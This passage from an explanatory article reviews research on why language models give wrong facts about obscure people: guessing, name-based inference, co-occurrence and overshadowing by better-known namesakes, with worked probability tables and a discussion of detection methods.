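To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even split over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C. The training was otherwise the same, so the answers to the unfamiliar examples must have caused the difference.

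In a similar experiment on trivia, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model declined at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

A model's default answer can also be the same every time. Kang and colleagues trained reward models, which score other models' answers, on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct. As test answers became less familiar, these models increasingly rated them as correct, even when they were wrong. By the same logic, a model whose fine-tuning examples gave similar birthplaces for most little-known botanists might name one of those towns for every botanist it had never encountered. Its errors would be stable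 even though it was guessing.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model was asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, and wrote about a small, yellow, furry dog called Sam who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model took the name Sam from the question, so the answer was not entirely a blind guess, though the rest may be generic.

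### What newer models do

Newer models decline to answer more often in some settings, as GPT-5-mini does on SimpleQA, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and gave the first answer only if they were. The method reduced the number of wrong answers on SimpleQA for all four models, but also the number of right answers.

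If a model guesses a birthday twice, with every day equally likely, the two guesses will match only once in 365 tries, so this check should remove almost all such guesses. A wrong answer that passes must have matched a second answer, unless the model misjudged the comparison. Wrong answers that do match must come from guesses concentrated on a few dates or from something other than guessing.

Models can also guess which entity a question is about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out what they refer to, and models that answered them anyway were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated what they assumed the question referred to or mentioned the missing context. Across all questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A reader usually can't tell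 from the wording that a model has picked one of several namesakes.

### A false fact about only one person

Guessing can explain errors that vary from one answer to the next, and default answers that a model gives for many obscure entities. It is a much weaker explanation when a model repeatedly gives one entity a specific false attribute that it doesn't give to similar entities.

One way to distinguish a default guess from an association with a particular name is to change the name. If a model gives Bruges as an obscure botanist's hometown in ten samples out of ten, and does the same for nine other obscure botanists, Bruges is probably a default. If the other nine get a mixture of towns, with Bruges appearing 5% of the time, a shared default is very unlikely to explain the first result. At that rate, the chance of getting Bruges ten times in a row would be $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten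 trillion. Something about the first botanist's name, or the text in which it appeared, must favour Bruges.

The error about Brian Hood appears to be of this kind. Much of what ChatGPT wrote about him was accurate, so it had learned something about him, and a generic guess about an Australian mayor would be unlikely to include a prison term over banknote contracts. Nobody seems to have asked ChatGPT the same questions about comparable mayors, so the comparison is informal.

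The guessing view could explain repeated errors if the model guesses from clues in the question. For example, a Flemish surname might make a Flemish town more likely, so the model would repeatedly give that person the same town. This is plausible, but the error would then repeat because of the clue and the model's response to it, with ignorance of the true birthplace explaining only why the model has to guess. This account also goes beyond the arbitrary-facts theorem, which assumes that the answer to one question carries no information about the answer to another.

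The same assumption, that each question has only one correct answer apart from "I don't know", excludes namesakes from the theory. A question about a shared name may have several correct answers, depending on whom the user means. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of ambiguity among the limits of their framework, since they judge an answer from the question and response alone.

They also discuss causes of error other than missing facts. A model may copy false statements from its training text, or it may be badly suited to the task. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1 and the question contains everything needed to work it out. Those answers varied far less than guesses at a birthday would. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble because it receives words as tokens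 instead of single letters.

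## The view that a name suggests the answer

The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that one person's details can't be used to predict another's. That is roughly true of birthdays but not of nationality, because surnames run in families and vary by language. A model that has read about many people whose surnames end in "-kov" can make a good guess at where the next one was born. On this view, a model uses such clues when it lacks the fact itself, and it is just as confident when the person doesn't fit the pattern. For example, it would give a Petkov from Toronto the same wrong birthplace every time.

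BERT, a Google model from 2018, fills in blanks in sentences. *E-BERT* (2019) examined its results on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts, and argued that many answers could come from the name alone. For example, the missing word in "Fulvio Tomizza used to communicate in" is "Italian". The paper therefore filtered out questions that a person's name gave away, judging by what BERT itself associated with the name. This removed 63% of the questions about the language a person used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality. Later models also did worse on the remaining questions. For example, *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that CoLAKE's score on the larger part of the test fell from 28.8 to 20.4.

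Recent work tries to use the same clues. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) describes models that learn links between character patterns and nationality, such as between the ending "-ovich" and Russia, Ukraine and Serbia. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) proposes having a model recall famous people with the same name and infer the nationality from theirs. For example, "Tanaka" would lead the model to the politician Kakuei Tanaka, and then to Japan.

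### An experiment with invented people

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled how strongly a surname predicted a person's attributes. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability $\rho$, they gave a person the attribute assigned to that person's surname, and otherwise they chose one at random from all the possible values. Surnames are therefore unrelated to attributes at $\rho = 0$ and fully determine them at $\rho = 1$.

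Wang and colleagues trained small models similar to GPT-2 on text that described 10,000 people, using 50 different sentence templates for each. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000 people. The training text contained no false statements, so the models could not have copied any errors from it.

The test of the detectors used 2,000 people from the training text and a fictitious counterpart for each, made by changing the middle name. The model was asked for everyone's birthplace, and each detector had to separate answers about the original people from answers about their counterparts. Three detectors measured the model's uncertainty about the tokens it produced. Another used a statistic of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words, and the last was a probe on the hidden states.

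Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but all of them performed worse as $\rho$ rose, and at 0.9 most no longer separated the groups with reasonable precision. As $\rho$ rose, the answers about fictitious people also matched the birthplace assigned to the surname more often.

The changed middle names make these answers hard to interpret. A fictitious Gracie Anna Howell shares two names with the Gracie Tessa Howell in the training text, so a model might give her Gracie Tessa's birthplace because it conflates the two women, not because it infers a city from the surname. At $\rho = 0.9$ the two explanations usually predict the same city, because Gracie Tessa was probably born in the city assigned to Howells.

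A second run avoids most of this problem. Wang and colleagues continued the training of an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on a mixture of web text and the invented profiles. They compared people from the training text with randomly invented people rather than with near-copies. The detectors again did badly at high $\rho$, which supports the surname explanation and shows that the effect is not confined to tiny models trained from scratch.

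The clue can also be something other than a name. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tied one attribute, profession, to a particular phrasing of the question. The detector based on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own answer a lower probability, had an AUROC of about 1.0 without this link and fell steeply as the link grew stronger.

### Refusal training and larger models

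Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to reply "I don't know" about invented people who did not appear in the training text. These people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's names. The researchers then measured accuracy on 5,000 known people and the refusal rate on 5,000 unknown ones.

As $\rho$ rose, the models answered more questions about strangers and fewer about people they had learned. Almost all of the accuracy lost on known people came from unnecessary refusals rather than false answers. This is likely because a strong surname clue produces the same confident answer for a known person and a stranger, so the model has little basis for deciding which questions to refuse.

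Models from about 100 million to about 1 billion parameters showed the same decline. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone solves the problem, but the range is narrow and even the largest model is tiny by commercial standards. Scale might still reduce the number of people for whom a model needs the clue, because a larger model can memorise more facts about obscure people. The experiment doesn't test this, because the strangers appear nowhere in the training text, so no model could have memorised facts about them.

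### An example with 200 birthplaces

Suppose there are 200 possible birthplaces, and a model has learned the link between surname and birthplace exactly but knows nothing else about the person. The town tied to the surname has probability

$$p = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{200},$$

and each of the other 199 towns has probability $(1-\rho)/200$. The table gives the entropy of this distribution and the chance that ten samples all name the surname's town.

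| $\rho$ | Probability of the surname's town | Entropy | Ten samples agree, temperature 1 | Ten samples agree, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 5.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1045 | 5.08 | about 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5025 | 3.33 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.9005 | 0.85 | 35% | 99.9% |

At $\rho = 0$ the model guesses evenly, as in the previous section, and its answers scatter at any temperature. At $\rho = 0.9$ and temperature 1, all ten samples agree 35% of the time, and exactly one differs another 39% of the time, which gives a semantic entropy of only 0.33. At temperature 0.5, even the moderate clue in the third row produces ten matching answers almost every time.

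If two people share a surname but only one was born in the usual town, the model has the same distribution for both, because it knows only the surname. At $\rho = 0.9$, it gives the true birthplace of the person born elsewhere a probability of 0.0005, so asking again would produce the right answer about once in 2,000 attempts. A detector that works from this distribution gives both people the same score, so it would have an AUROC of 0.5 at separating the model's right answers about strangers from its wrong ones.

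Most of those answers would be right, however. Out of 1,000 strangers with surnames like these, about 900 were born in the expected town. A model that always names the expected town with a confidence of 0.9 is well calibrated, but it is wrong about the other 100 or so every time. This fits the previous section's argument that errors can make up only a small share of a calibrated model's confident answers. Guessing from clues therefore works well on average, and its errors fall on people who are unusual for their names.

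Wang and colleagues define hallucination differently. The people they ask about do not exist, so any birthplace a model gives is invented, even the expected town. Their AUROC scores therefore measure how well a detector distinguishes what a model has memorised from what it has inferred. That distinction matters to users who want to know whether an answer rests on evidence about the person, but a low score does not mean that most of the undetected answers would be false for real people.

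Detection should also be easier in the example than it was in the experiment. If a model gives known people the same correct answer every time, ten samples at temperature 1 would separate them from strangers at $\rho = 0.9$ with an AUROC of about 0.82, since all ten samples would also agree for about 35% of strangers. The detectors in the experiment did not use sampling, but perplexity should in principle distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one near 1. Most detectors failed, which suggests that the models' probabilities were too noisy for known people, or too high for strangers, for such a small gap to be detected.

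### Why a model that generalises keeps the clue

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that this failure is hard to avoid. Their argument concerns kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at known points, giving nearby points more weight. A setting called the bandwidth determines how far each known point's influence reaches.

In their setting, each person is a point on a sphere and each answer is either +1 or −1. In a region covering a share of the sphere close to $\rho$, 99% of the answers are +1 in one half and 99% are −1 in the other, so a person's location nearly determines the answer. Elsewhere, each answer is random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, and a model can only memorise it. The size of a prediction serves as the model's confidence, and a detector flags any prediction whose size is below a fixed threshold.

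The result depends on how closely the model fits its training data. If a penalty keeps the prediction smooth, the model learns the pattern but not the coin tosses, so its predictions are uncertain even for people in the training data. With a very narrow bandwidth, it memorises every training point and predicts 0 everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, because the model is confident only about people in the training data, but it has learned nothing that applies to a new person.

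The main theorem covers a model that fits every training point exactly and still predicts new ones well. Wang and colleagues choose this case because large language models must also memorise many facts and generalise. They prove that, with enough data, such a model's predictions for new points in the patterned region are nearly 0.98 in size, the average answer there ($0.99 - 0.01$). A detector with any threshold below 0.98 will therefore let them through.

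The proof assumes that the kernel is smooth, that the pattern is simple enough for the kernel to represent, and that the training points are distinct. It also assumes either that the number of dimensions grows with the data at a suitable rate or that the kernel has a narrow spike added to it, which lets the model fit individual points without disturbing its predictions elsewhere. The argument extends to neural networks through a known result about extremely wide networks, which are an idealisation of the models people use. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained small ordinary networks on the same kind of data, and the AUROC of a confidence-based detector fell steadily as $\rho$ rose.

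The theorem also doesn't rule out using confidence to detect such errors. A model that fits its training data exactly predicts +1 or −1 for people in that data, so a threshold between 0.98 and 1 could in theory separate them from everyone else. In the patterned region, 99% of the confident predictions about people outside the data are right. The theorem does support the narrower claim that a model which generalises will be confident about people outside its training data, and only slightly less confident than it is about people in it.

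### The test on real models

Nobody can set $\rho$ in a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used a substitute for it. They put the SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. A language model extracted the entities from the question and from that answer. They then measured how far the two sets of entities overlapped in Wikipedia,

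$$J = \frac{|A_q \cap A_a|}{|A_q \cup A_a|},$$

where $A_q$ is the set of articles that mention the question's entities and $A_a$ the set that mention the answer's. If 30 articles mention both and 1,000 mention at least one, $J$ is 0.03. They sorted the questions into five groups by this value.

As the overlap rose, a larger share of the ten runs gave the most common answer, and the models reported higher confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. For the two smaller models, Wang and colleagues could also run the detectors from the synthetic experiment. Every detector got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

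In one of their cases, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the ACM (0.0785) as with the Academy (0.0099). Wang and colleagues interpret the error as a general association overriding a fact about one person. But Adve's name also overlaps more with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002), so it too favoured the wrong answer.

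### Objections to co-occurrence as the cause

Co-occurrence in Wikipedia is only a proxy for what a model absorbed from its much larger training text. More seriously, it rises with real knowledge as well as with misleading associations. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared several measures of how familiar a fact is and found that co-occurrence between the question's subject and the right answer correlated most strongly with accuracy. Questions with high co-occurrence should therefore get more right answers, which models also tend to repeat. Wang and colleagues say that the rise in confidence holds even for wrong answers, but they describe their averages as covering the models' responses in general, so some of the rise may reflect knowledge.

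Ni and colleagues ran a better test by looking at wrong answers separately. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and used the probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence. They then correlated confidence with co-occurrence, controlling for how well known the question's subject and the answer were. Among wrong answers by ChatGPT (the 2023 version of GPT-3.5), the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. For the five open models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The correlation did not weaken as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding about scale.

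For birthplaces, by contrast, the correlation for wrong answers essentially disappeared, falling between −0.10 and 0.04 in the three models tested. The typical player and city appeared together in only one Wikipedia article, so any association between them was probably weak. But ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were far from random. Only 13% of them were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong directors and 82% of its wrong performers. Part of that gap must be because there are fewer plausible cities than directors. The rest suggests that the model fell back on a small set of cities for players it didn't know, perhaps because the question mentions basketball. Ni and colleagues took one greedy answer per question, so the repetition is across people and doesn't show that the model would repeat the same city for one person at temperature 1.

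These are all correlations, but Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the training text in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They invented 50 pairs of people, gave each pair four shared facts and one that told them apart, and trained three existing models further on text about them. The text mentioned a shared fact more often with one person than with the other, and the size of the imbalance varied in five steps. The models' preference for the person more often paired with the fact rose at every step. Across the whole range, it rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. This is good evidence that exposure can cause a preference, though the extra training affected only the last four layers of each model, and the experiment didn't measure how often the models repeated a wrong answer.

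Tong and colleagues also found that strong associations are not a sign of error. They gave models questions about scientists with two candidate answers, and measured how much more often a model mentioned an attribute when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The difference averaged 0.337 for questions the models got wrong and 0.319 for those they got right. They propose that a question activates several associations at once, and that the model errs when those favouring the wrong candidate outweigh the rest. In one example, a question describes a musician on Warner Bros. Records who did not play with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Eric Clapton and leaves Rod Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. They suggest that the record label is more closely tied to Clapton in the training text.

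A model can also link two names without knowing how they are related. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models tend to learn which words appear together rather than the fact itself. Learning co-occurrence is often enough for simple questions but fails when a task requires reasoning with the fact. A detector that reads the model's hidden states could tell the two kinds of learning apart only if they leave different traces there.

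### Real clues are less tidy

In the synthetic profiles, each surname points to one value, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other values. Real names are less regular. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* notes that migration and international marriage weaken the link between name and nationality, and an ending such as "-ovich" points to several countries.

Samples agree much less often when a second candidate is nearly as likely as the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surname suggests Russia with probability 0.5 and Ukraine with probability 0.45, with the other 0.05 spread thinly. At temperature 0.5, Russia's share rises only to about 0.55, and ten samples all agree about 0.3% of the time. In the table above, a favoured town that also had a probability of about 0.5 produced ten matching answers 95% of the time, because each of its rivals was much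 less likely. The synthetic results probably overstate how often a real surname leads to a stable error, except for names that belong almost entirely to one country.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) probed eight models, including GPT-5, about 50 attributes of 100 famous people and 100 invented people with realistic names. Each probe asked a model to complete a sentence at temperature 0, in up to five wordings and with different opening letters for the answer. They called a model confident if its completions converged on one value. Confidence was generally lower for the invented people. Across both groups, confidence was higher for attributes with few possible values or a link to the name, such as gender and native language, than for open-ended ones, such as a medical condition or a godparent.

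The invented people had first and last names from different origins. Such names give conflicting clues, so the test may understate how confident models are about strangers with ordinary names. Staufer and Morehouse list overestimating what a name implies as one of three typical failures. Another is collapsing onto a default answer, as when many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness, whoever the person was. Both failures produce repeated answers, but only the first depends on the name.

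### Which details should repeat

If a name suggests the answer, a model should repeat the same error when the name strongly favours one value over all others. Nationality and native language are the best candidates for such errors, because many surnames point strongly to one of each. Gender is similar, since a first name usually indicates it. Wrong birthdays should vary, because a name gives no clue to the date. Wrong spouses' names and dissertation titles should also vary, although the answers may stay similar in kind, as with the three plausible titles that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai's thesis.

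Errors about birthplace can be partly stable. A Flemish surname may lead a model to call a Dutch botanist Belgian in all ten samples but name several different Belgian towns as the birthplace. The error would then be stable for a question about nationality and scattered for a question about the town, although both answers rely on the surname. The model would also repeat the same town if one place dominated what it had learned about people with such names, or if a low temperature made it consistently choose a town that was only slightly more likely than the others.

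Brian Hood's surname can't explain why ChatGPT said he went to prison, since nothing about "Hood" suggests bribery. Co-occurrence is a more plausible cause. If the training text included reports that mentioned him alongside the charges and convictions, a model that had learned which words appear together, but not who did what, could have described him as one of the culprits.

Changing a name can expose a default, and changing one part of it at a time could also separate these two causes. If the surname causes an error, the model should give the same wrong answer for invented people with that surname. An error that comes from an association with one particular person should disappear when the first name changes, even if the surname stays.

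## The view that a better-known entity takes over

In the surname experiments, the model had no fact about the stranger and inferred one from the name. A rival view is that the model may have learned the right fact but gives a more common one instead. Suppose a little-known botanist from Ghent has the same name as a famous cyclist from Bruges. The training text mentioned the botanist's birthplace a few times but linked the name to the cyclist far more often, so the model answers "Bruges" even when the question includes the words "the botanist". Researchers call this overshadowing.

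### Two definitions of overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, study questions with more than one condition. A request for female researchers in deep learning has two, the field and the sex. Condition $A$ overshadows condition $B$ if

$$p(y \mid AB) \approx p(y \mid A),$$

where $y$ is the model's answer. The model then answers much as it would if the question left $B$ out. In their example, a model asked for female deep learning researchers names Yoshua Bengio, who is a man.

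Some details shouldn't change the answer, so the formula doesn't identify an error by itself. The error occurs when the training text correctly states that $A$ with $B$ gives $C$ and that $A$ with $D$ gives $E$, but the model answers $C$ to a question about $A$ and $D$. Zhang and colleagues call this an amalgamated hallucination.

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) restate the idea in terms of the prompt's wording. They divide a prompt into a shared part, $X_{\text{share}}$, and a distinguishing part, which is either the common $x_a$, with answer $Y_a$, or the rare $x_b$, with answer $Y_b$. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives $X_{\text{share}}$ with $x_b$ and produces $Y_a$. For example, a model asked to complete "A famous singer in North Korea is" names Kim Jong Un, because the rest of the sentence outweighs "singer".

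In the case of the botanist, the shared part would be the name and the rare part would be the word "botanist".

### A famous and an obscure bearer of one name

Suppose the training text gives the cyclist's birthplace, Bruges, 1,000 times and the botanist's 10 times, and the model's probabilities are proportional to those counts. If the model ignores the word "botanist", it names Bruges with probability 1,000/1,010, or 99%. The table shows how this probability changes as the botanist becomes better known.

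| Mentions of the cyclist and the botanist | Probability of "Bruges" | Ten samples all say "Bruges", temperature 1 | The same, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10 | 0.990 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 and 100 | 0.909 | 39% | 91% |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.667 | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 and 900 | 0.526 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The conflation is stable when one person is much more famous than the other. When the two are about equally famous, the answers alternate between the two towns, and the semantic entropy is close to 0.69, the maximum for two distinct answers.

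A model will rarely ignore a detail completely. Suppose the word "botanist" multiplies the odds of "Ghent" by $k$. With 1,000 and 10 mentions,

$$P(\text{Ghent}) = \frac{10k}{1000 + 10k}.$$

A tenfold boost gives the right answer 9% of the time, a hundredfold boost 50%, and a boost of 10,000 gives it 99% of the time. The same pair of people can therefore produce a stable error, a mixture of answers or a correct answer, depending on how much weight the model gives to the detail. This assumes that probabilities are proportional to the number of mentions, which is only roughly true of real models.

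### How the error rate grows with imbalance

The 2024 study looked for the effect in an existing model, OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, the model included Barack and Michelle Obama in its list. The training text had 15,446 mentions on the heterosexual side and 4,045 on the homosexual side. The study gives a handful of such examples and no overall error rate.

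Its controlled experiments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on artificial facts about when and where events happened, people's gender, and who did or did not fit a description. In the training sets for each task, common examples outnumbered rare ones by 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1. Another test used random strings of tokens so that the models could not draw on earlier knowledge.

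Their measure is a relative error rate,

$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}}, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}}, x_a)}.$$

$R$ is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, where it is wrong, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is right. Without this division, a model that has learned little could look safe. The table shows $R$ as a percentage for some of the tests.

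| Model and task | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, time of event | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, time of event | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B, place of event | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-7B, negation | 73.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-160M, random tokens | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
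| Pythia-2.8B, random tokens | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |

The error rate rises with imbalance in every row. Zhang and colleagues set the imbalance themselves, so this is good evidence that the imbalance causes the errors.

### The reported law

The 2025 paper turns these trends into a formula. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random token sequences and varied three quantities one at a time. Relative popularity $P$ is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length $L$ is the length of the shared and rare parts together, divided by the length of the rare part. In the North Korean example, six shared tokens and one rare token give $L = 7$. The third quantity, $S$, is the model's size. They report that

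$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \quad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \quad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c},$$

where the Greek letters and the terms with a subscript $c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in popularity adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 20 or from 10 to 100. The researchers used the curves from the random sequences to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions missed by 8.0% of the measured value on average.

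The law describes the tested range but can't hold far beyond it, because the logarithm grows without limit and the common answer can't make up more than 100% of the replies to the rare question. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1. A famous person can easily have 10,000 times as many mentions as an obscure namesake, so the law is of little use for predicting the error rate in such cases.

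The claim about size is weaker than the claim about popularity. The 2024 results on random tokens include five Pythia models, which differ mainly in size. Between the 160-million-parameter model and the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the error rate averaged over the four ratios rose only from 77.3% to 82.1%, and at the 100-to-1 ratio the smallest model made more of these errors than the largest. Pythia and Llama models also differ in design and earlier training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

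Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to over-generalisation. A model that sees many examples of a pattern learns to apply it to new cases, and it also applies the pattern where a rare exception should hold. Their theoretical argument rests on a bound of the form

$$\mathcal{R} \lesssim \hat{\mathcal{R}} + 2\mu\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the error on new examples of the common kind, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ the error on the training examples, $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ a measure of how easily the model could fit random noise, $\delta$ the allowed chance that the bound fails and $m$ the number of common examples. The factor $\mu$ shrinks as the shared part gets longer. More common examples and a longer shared part both lower the bound, so the common pattern generalises better. The bound covers only the common facts, however, and the harm to rare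 ones is an inference. An experiment in the 2024 paper supports that inference, since increasing weight decay, a training setting that usually helps models generalise, also increased the error rate.

### Whether the model had learned the rare fact

A high error rate could mean that the model has stored the rare fact but the common one overrides it, or that the model has not learned the rare fact yet. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random sequences like those above and measured the relative error rate after every pass through the data.

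The rate rose to nearly 100% and then fell as training continued. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that common examples account for most of the training loss early on, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned them, rare examples make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct the model's errors on them.

Larger models reached the peak earlier but recovered faster, so whether a larger model makes more of these errors can depend on when training stops. The law's size term would then describe one stage of training. The error-prone period was also shorter when the common facts were more popular, but this result depends on the design. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so making the common facts more popular left fewer rare facts for the model to learn.

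For an obscure person, training may well stop before the recovery. Each rare fact appears a few times among trillions of tokens, and training doesn't keep repeating it until the loss falls. The error would then look like overshadowing from outside, but the model would never have learned the botanist's birthplace properly.

Better evidence that a model has stored the fact comes from attempts to recover it without further training. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues proposed a decoding method, CoDA, that works in four steps:

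1. Remove one token at a time from the prompt and compute the model's next-token probabilities again.
2. Compare them with the probabilities for the full prompt, keeping only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.
3. If removing a token leaves the model favouring much the same answers, treat the token as overshadowed.
4. Choose the answer that gains most from that token, by subtracting the log-probability without it from the log-probability with it.

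If the botanist has 100 mentions, the cyclist has 1,000, and the word "botanist" multiplies the odds of Ghent by five, then the model gives Bruges a probability of 0.667 and Ghent 0.333 when the word is in the prompt. Without the word, the probabilities are 0.909 and 0.091. Bruges scores $\ln(0.667/0.909) \approx -0.31$ and Ghent scores $\ln(0.333/0.091) \approx 1.30$, so the method picks Ghent. The method would probably fail if the cyclist had 100,000 mentions and the botanist 10, because Ghent's probability would then fall below the 1% cut-off.

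On questions about when an event happened, the method raised accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 39.5% to 61.2% for Mistral-7B. The largest gain was 27.9 percentage points, from 21.6% to 49.5%, on random sequences with Mistral-7B. For Llama, the method corrected at least 40% of the errors that greedy decoding made on the time questions. Some of those corrections could be lucky guesses, since steering a model away from the common answer improves its odds when there are few other answers. Even so, the model's parameters probably held many of the rare facts that it failed to give.

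The other two benchmarks in the paper don't test stored facts in this way. NQ-Swap gives the model a document with the true answer replaced by another entity, and the model should answer with the replacement. MemoTrap includes requests to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. Accuracy rose by up to 18.3 points on NQ-Swap and 13.1 on MemoTrap, but in both cases the prompt already contained the information the model needed.

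An earlier version of the method, in the 2024 paper, cut error rates by 11.2% to 39.4% of their original level. For Llama-2-7B on event times at a ratio of 100 to 1, the rate fell from 70.5% to 52.4%. In the same experiments, repeating the overshadowed condition in the prompt raised the error rate about as often as it lowered it.

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues also sampled several answers and had the model select the most consistent one. This did worse than greedy decoding in 9 of 14 comparisons, including all four on the overshadowing data. They suggest that the method reinforces the popular answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which would favour that answer further.

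### What wrong answers tend to name

Fine-tuning on artificial facts shows the effects imbalance can have, but not how often popular entities take over in ordinary questions. To study this, Ni and colleagues compared each wrong answer about a film, song or basketball player with the correct one. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

In about 40% to 70% of its wrong answers, depending on the question set, ChatGPT named an entity more popular than the correct one. In about 20% to 40%, it named an entity that appears with the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer does. The two groups overlap, and together they cover most of the wrong answers.

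The first figure is less striking when compared with chance. If a model picked a wrong director at random from the same pool as the right one, the wrong director would be the more popular of the two about half the time. For the five open models, the share was between 44% and 64% on films and songs, which is close to that baseline. On basketball players' birthplaces it was 69% to 79%, which suggests a preference for well-known cities, although the baseline there is above half. Models are wrong more often when the true city is little known, so a city picked at random would be better known than the true one more than half the time.

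The wrong directors ChatGPT named were mostly obscure. The median one had a Wikipedia page in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the true director. Co-occurrence also explains fewer errors in the open models. On films and songs, their wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the true answer did in only 5% to 16% of cases. For most of these models, the typical wrong director or performer shared no Wikipedia article with the film or song.

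The results also don't show that the wrong answers were stable. Ni and colleagues' main confidence measure is the average probability of an answer's tokens, which was 0.765 for wrong answers across the six models. When they instead scored how well repeated samples at temperature 1 agreed, wrong answers averaged only 0.32. The two figures are compatible because, for example, a three-token name with token probabilities of 0.3, 1 and 1 averages 0.77, although the model produces it only 30% of the time. A heavily overshadowed answer would score near 1 on both measures, so most of these errors are probably of some other kind.

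Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. To show that a better-known entity causes the error, researchers would have to change that entity and keep everything else the same. They could invent an obscure person, mention that person's birthplace 10 times in the training text, and add a namesake born in a different town, with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 mentions. A control version would give the second person the same mentions under a different name. If the model gave the second person's birthplace only when the names matched, and more often as the mentions increased, the shared name would be the cause. If it made the same error in the control, the cause would be that the second person's town had become a common answer.

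### Shared conditions and shared names

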